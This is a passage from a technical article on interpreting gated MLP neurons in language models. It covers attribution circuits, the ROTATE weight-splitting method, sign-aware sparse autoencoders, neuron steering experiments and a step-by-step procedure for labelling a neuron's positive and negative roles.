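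In a second study, Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They measured how much each neuron contributed to the sum of the five highest token scores, and kept only neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of it. This excludes every neuron with a negative attribution, such as one that helps "Austin" win by lowering the score of a rival answer in the top five. The resulting circuit therefore contains only neurons that raise the sum, and can't show how the model suppresses wrong answers.

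For the Dallas question, the procedure returned 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Their names end in a plus or a minus, as in L23/N8079-, presumably to show the sign of the activation. If so, 13 of the 23 helped to produce the answer with a negative activation, which is close to the share Oskin found in smaller gated models.

The same sign problem arises for connections between neurons. Suppose a neuron with an activation of −4 contributes +2 to the answer's score, and an earlier neuron accounts for −1 of that −4. The earlier neuron helps the answer because it strengthens a useful negative activation, even though its −1 looks like inhibition. Arora and colleagues divide the earlier neuron's contribution by the later neuron's activation and multiply by the later neuron's attribution. This gives (−1 / −4) × 2 = +0.5, which has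 the right sign.

One method tests a neuron by multiplying its activation by a chosen number instead of setting it to a fixed value. Doubling an activation of −1.5 gives −3, which strengthens the neuron's existing effect, whereas setting it to +3 would reverse that effect. Scaling only the neuron L23/N8079- changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions. The available description of this neuron, written by a language model, links it to the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

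An attribution score measures whether a neuron helped or hurt a particular prediction, which is often what people want to know when they label a neuron. Because the score describes only one prompt, it can't serve as a general label.

### Splitting the weights into channels

The methods above require running the model. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that needs only the weights. It is based on the idea that a neuron's weight vector often mixes several concepts, each of which would be clearer if separated from the others.

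ROTATE looks for a vector v, of the same length as the neuron's weight vector w, that minimises

−λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's dot products with the vocabulary) + 1 − cosine(v, w).

The first term rewards a vector that points sharply towards or away from a few tokens, the second keeps it close to the original weights, and λ sets the balance between them. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vector a vocabulary channel. They then mask the tokens that stand out in this channel and repeat the search, 50 times for each weight vector.

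They tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each channel and wrote 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the matching sentences. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer. The range was 33% to 49% for features from sparse autoencoders, a common alternative that learns its features from recorded activations.

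This test used only the gate weights, so it shows what makes a neuron active but not whether its activation is positive or negative. Avrahamy and colleagues address the sign when they combine channels into a description of the whole neuron. They sort the channels of the linear input weights by skew. A channel with positive skew points towards its main tokens, so those tokens should make the linear input value positive, while the main tokens of a channel with negative skew should make it negative. They then combine each group with all the gate channels to produce one description, so every neuron has one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations.

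Splitting by sign improved the descriptions in a small test on 20 Llama neurons, with a language model as the judge. For positive activations, the split version won 78.3% of its comparisons, while the version that kept all channels together won 35.0%. For negative activations, they won 57.5% and 37.5%. The split also still works under the sign flip, which reverses both the activation and the skew of the linear input channels and so only swaps the two descriptions.

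For example, one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it has an activation of 2.76 on a line of C code full of comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817". The linear input value is 1.76 on the code and −2.25 on the sentence. The output channels suggest that a positive activation promotes words like "negative" and "positive", as well as closing brackets and dashes, while a negative activation promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting". An ordinary list of the highest activations would include the code but not the sentence, although the activation on the sentence is larger in absolute value.

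A channel can differ from the weights it came from, however. Avrahamy and colleagues took the top 50 tokens of each channel and looked up their ranks in the projection of the neuron's original weights. For a sample of gate weights, the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, near the middle of the list. They present this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens that ordinary projection misses. But for output weights, a token in the middle of the list would have little direct effect, because the model adds the whole output vector and the other channels can cancel this one. Before concluding that a neuron promotes a channel's tokens, one should check w · u for those tokens using the original weights.

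Avrahamy and colleagues report that the method takes 6.7 GPU-hours per layer for Llama, or about nine days for all 32 layers on one H100 GPU. Another figure in their paper, 11 minutes per channel for a batch of 5,000 neurons, implies roughly four times as long. The method needs no text, but it isn't necessarily faster than *GLUScope*'s five days for a model of similar size.

ROTATE uses only the weights, so it cannot show how often each sign occurs or how strong the activations are. The "again" neuron's activations, for example, are mostly negative, though one would expect the opposite from its weights. The split by skew also assumes an open gate, because a closed gate reverses the relation between the linear input value and the activation. The search covers only directions that line up with the vocabulary, so it would miss entropy neurons.

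### Learned units with a sign

A sparse autoencoder replaces neurons with new units called latents. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of directions, using only a few from a long list at a time. Each latent has its own direction, and its value determines how much of that direction goes into the sum. In most designs this value can't be negative, so a latent's direct effect on a token always has the same sign, as with a ReLU neuron, and role labels work without correction.

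The drawback is that an autoencoder needs separate latents for "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", even if the two directions are exact opposites. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) use one latent for both. Its value is zero while the input's component along the latent's direction stays within a learned band, positive above the band and negative below it. If a fraction p of all features come in opposite pairs, this reduces the number of latents by a fraction p/2.

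They compared sign-aware autoencoders with 16,384 latents to ordinary gated ones with 32,768. ("Gated" here refers to the autoencoder's own design.) They trained both kinds on vectors recorded halfway through the layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The table shows the difference when about 64 latents are active at a time. R² measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the vectors, where 1 is perfect, and a dead latent is one that is almost never active.

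| Model | Vectors from | Change in R² with the sign-aware version | Change in the share of dead latents, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | MLP output | +0.016 | −73.5 |
| Pythia-1B | attention output | −0.008 | −34.9 |
| Pythia-1B | residual stream | +0.0005 | −54.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | MLP output | +0.022 | −82.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | attention output | −0.007 | −62.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | residual stream | −0.001 | −41.3 |

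With half as many latents, sign-aware autoencoders achieved almost the same quality or better and had far fewer dead latents. Part of the drop in dead latents comes from the smaller size, but sign-aware autoencoders also did better on MLP outputs than ordinary ones of the same size.

For MLP outputs, at least 28% of the sign-aware latents in Pythia-1B and 77% in SmolLM3-3B were clearly active in both the positive and negative directions. SmolLM3 has gated neurons and Pythia doesn't, which may explain some of the gap, but the models also differ in many other ways. An MLP output is also a sum over thousands of neurons, so it can point either way along a direction even if no single neuron changes sign.

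A latent used with both signs doesn't necessarily have opposite meanings on its two sides. Wieciech and colleagues examined the 64 most strongly active latents in each case. They found a recognisable contrast in at most one latent for the MLP outputs and in 12 for Pythia's attention outputs. One of those 12 has "Parent Revolution", the name of an American education group, on one side and words related to media that Rupert Murdoch owns on the other, and it is hard to see these as two ends of one scale.

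A sign-aware latent also brings back the problem that the ordinary design avoids. Its direction no longer shows whether it promotes or suppresses a token, and reversing both the direction and the value leaves the result unchanged. Anyone labeling such a latent has to describe two poles, as for a gated neuron. Wieciech and colleagues measured only how well the autoencoders rebuild vectors and preserve the model's predictions. They did not intervene on single latents, so we don't know whether labels for the two poles would predict what each pole does.

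### Pushing a neuron up and down

Descriptions and attributions are hypotheses about what a neuron does, and changing its activation can test them. For a gated neuron, the test has to push the activation both up and down. Neuron Personas, an online library, shows this across a whole model. Its creators pushed each of the model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one neuron at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. That count matches Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons.

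Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9%) contained a claim to be someone or something other than an AI, and another 35,074 were off topic. The library stores a reply for each direction, so a visitor can see whether a neuron has an effect in only one. "Up" and "down" refer to the stored version of the neuron, so the flip would swap these labels without changing the pair of replies.

The experiment shows what a neuron can do when someone forces its activation, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text. A push can exceed any activation the neuron normally has, or go in a direction it rarely takes. The "review" neuron is never strongly negative in the recorded texts, so a push to −10 would produce an effect that the model practically never produces by itself. A single question also tests only one kind of effect. A neuron that raises "again" after "once" would probably leave the answer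 to "Who are you?" unchanged.

Avrahamy and colleagues use a related test that reads the output weights in both directions. They give the model a few examples in which a word is repeated, then insert a neuron's output vector in place of a word and record what the model writes. To find the tokens at the opposite end, they multiply the vector by a negative number before inserting it. They also removed one channel at a time. For the Gemma neuron that responds to "wasn't until", removing the channel for "wasn't" and similar words reduced the share of such words in the output from about 18% to 2%, while removing an unrelated channel had little effect. The test confirms that the weights contain the concept, but it doesn't use the neuron's natural activations, so it can't show which end the neuron promotes in a given text.

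Scaling a neuron's own activation, as Arora and colleagues do, stays closer to normal behaviour because it starts from the sign and size that the text produces. Setting activations to zero for only one sign combination is even more informative about a role label because it tests each part of the label separately.

### Labelling one gated neuron

The following procedure combines these methods, using the "again" neuron as an example. A million tokens of text should be enough to start for a single neuron, since even a combination that occurs at only 1% of tokens would appear about 10,000 times.

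1. Choose one version of the neuron's weights and note it with the exact name of the model. For the example, take the version whose output weights point towards "again".
2. Compute w · u for every token and write down both ends of the list. Do not call either end "promoted" yet.
3. Run the model on the kind of text that the label should cover. Record the gate value, the linear input value and the activation at every token, then count the four sign combinations and add up the sizes of the activations in each. For the "again" neuron, the most common combination is an open gate with a negative linear input value.
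4. For each combination, read the texts with the strongest activations and a random sample of the others. Multiply the sign of the activation by the sign of w · u to see whether the neuron raises or lowers the tokens in question.
5. Find the positions where one of these tokens is a plausible next word, and calculate the neuron's attribution there. In the last layer the direct-effect formula is enough, while earlier neurons need a gradient through the later layers. This step prevents thousands of irrelevant activations from outweighing the few that could change a prediction.
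6. On new texts, set the activation to zero in one sign combination at a time and measure how the probabilities of these tokens change. If they hardly change, leave that combination out of the label.
7. Write a label that contains the condition as well as the direction.

If one sign accounts for nearly all of the effect in steps 5 and 6, a short label such as "promotes 'review'" is accurate enough. The "again" neuron needs a longer label: "lowers 'again' at most tokens, most strongly before words like 'meanwhile', but raises it slightly after 'once', when the gate value and the linear input value are both negative". Without the results of step 6, this label is provisional.
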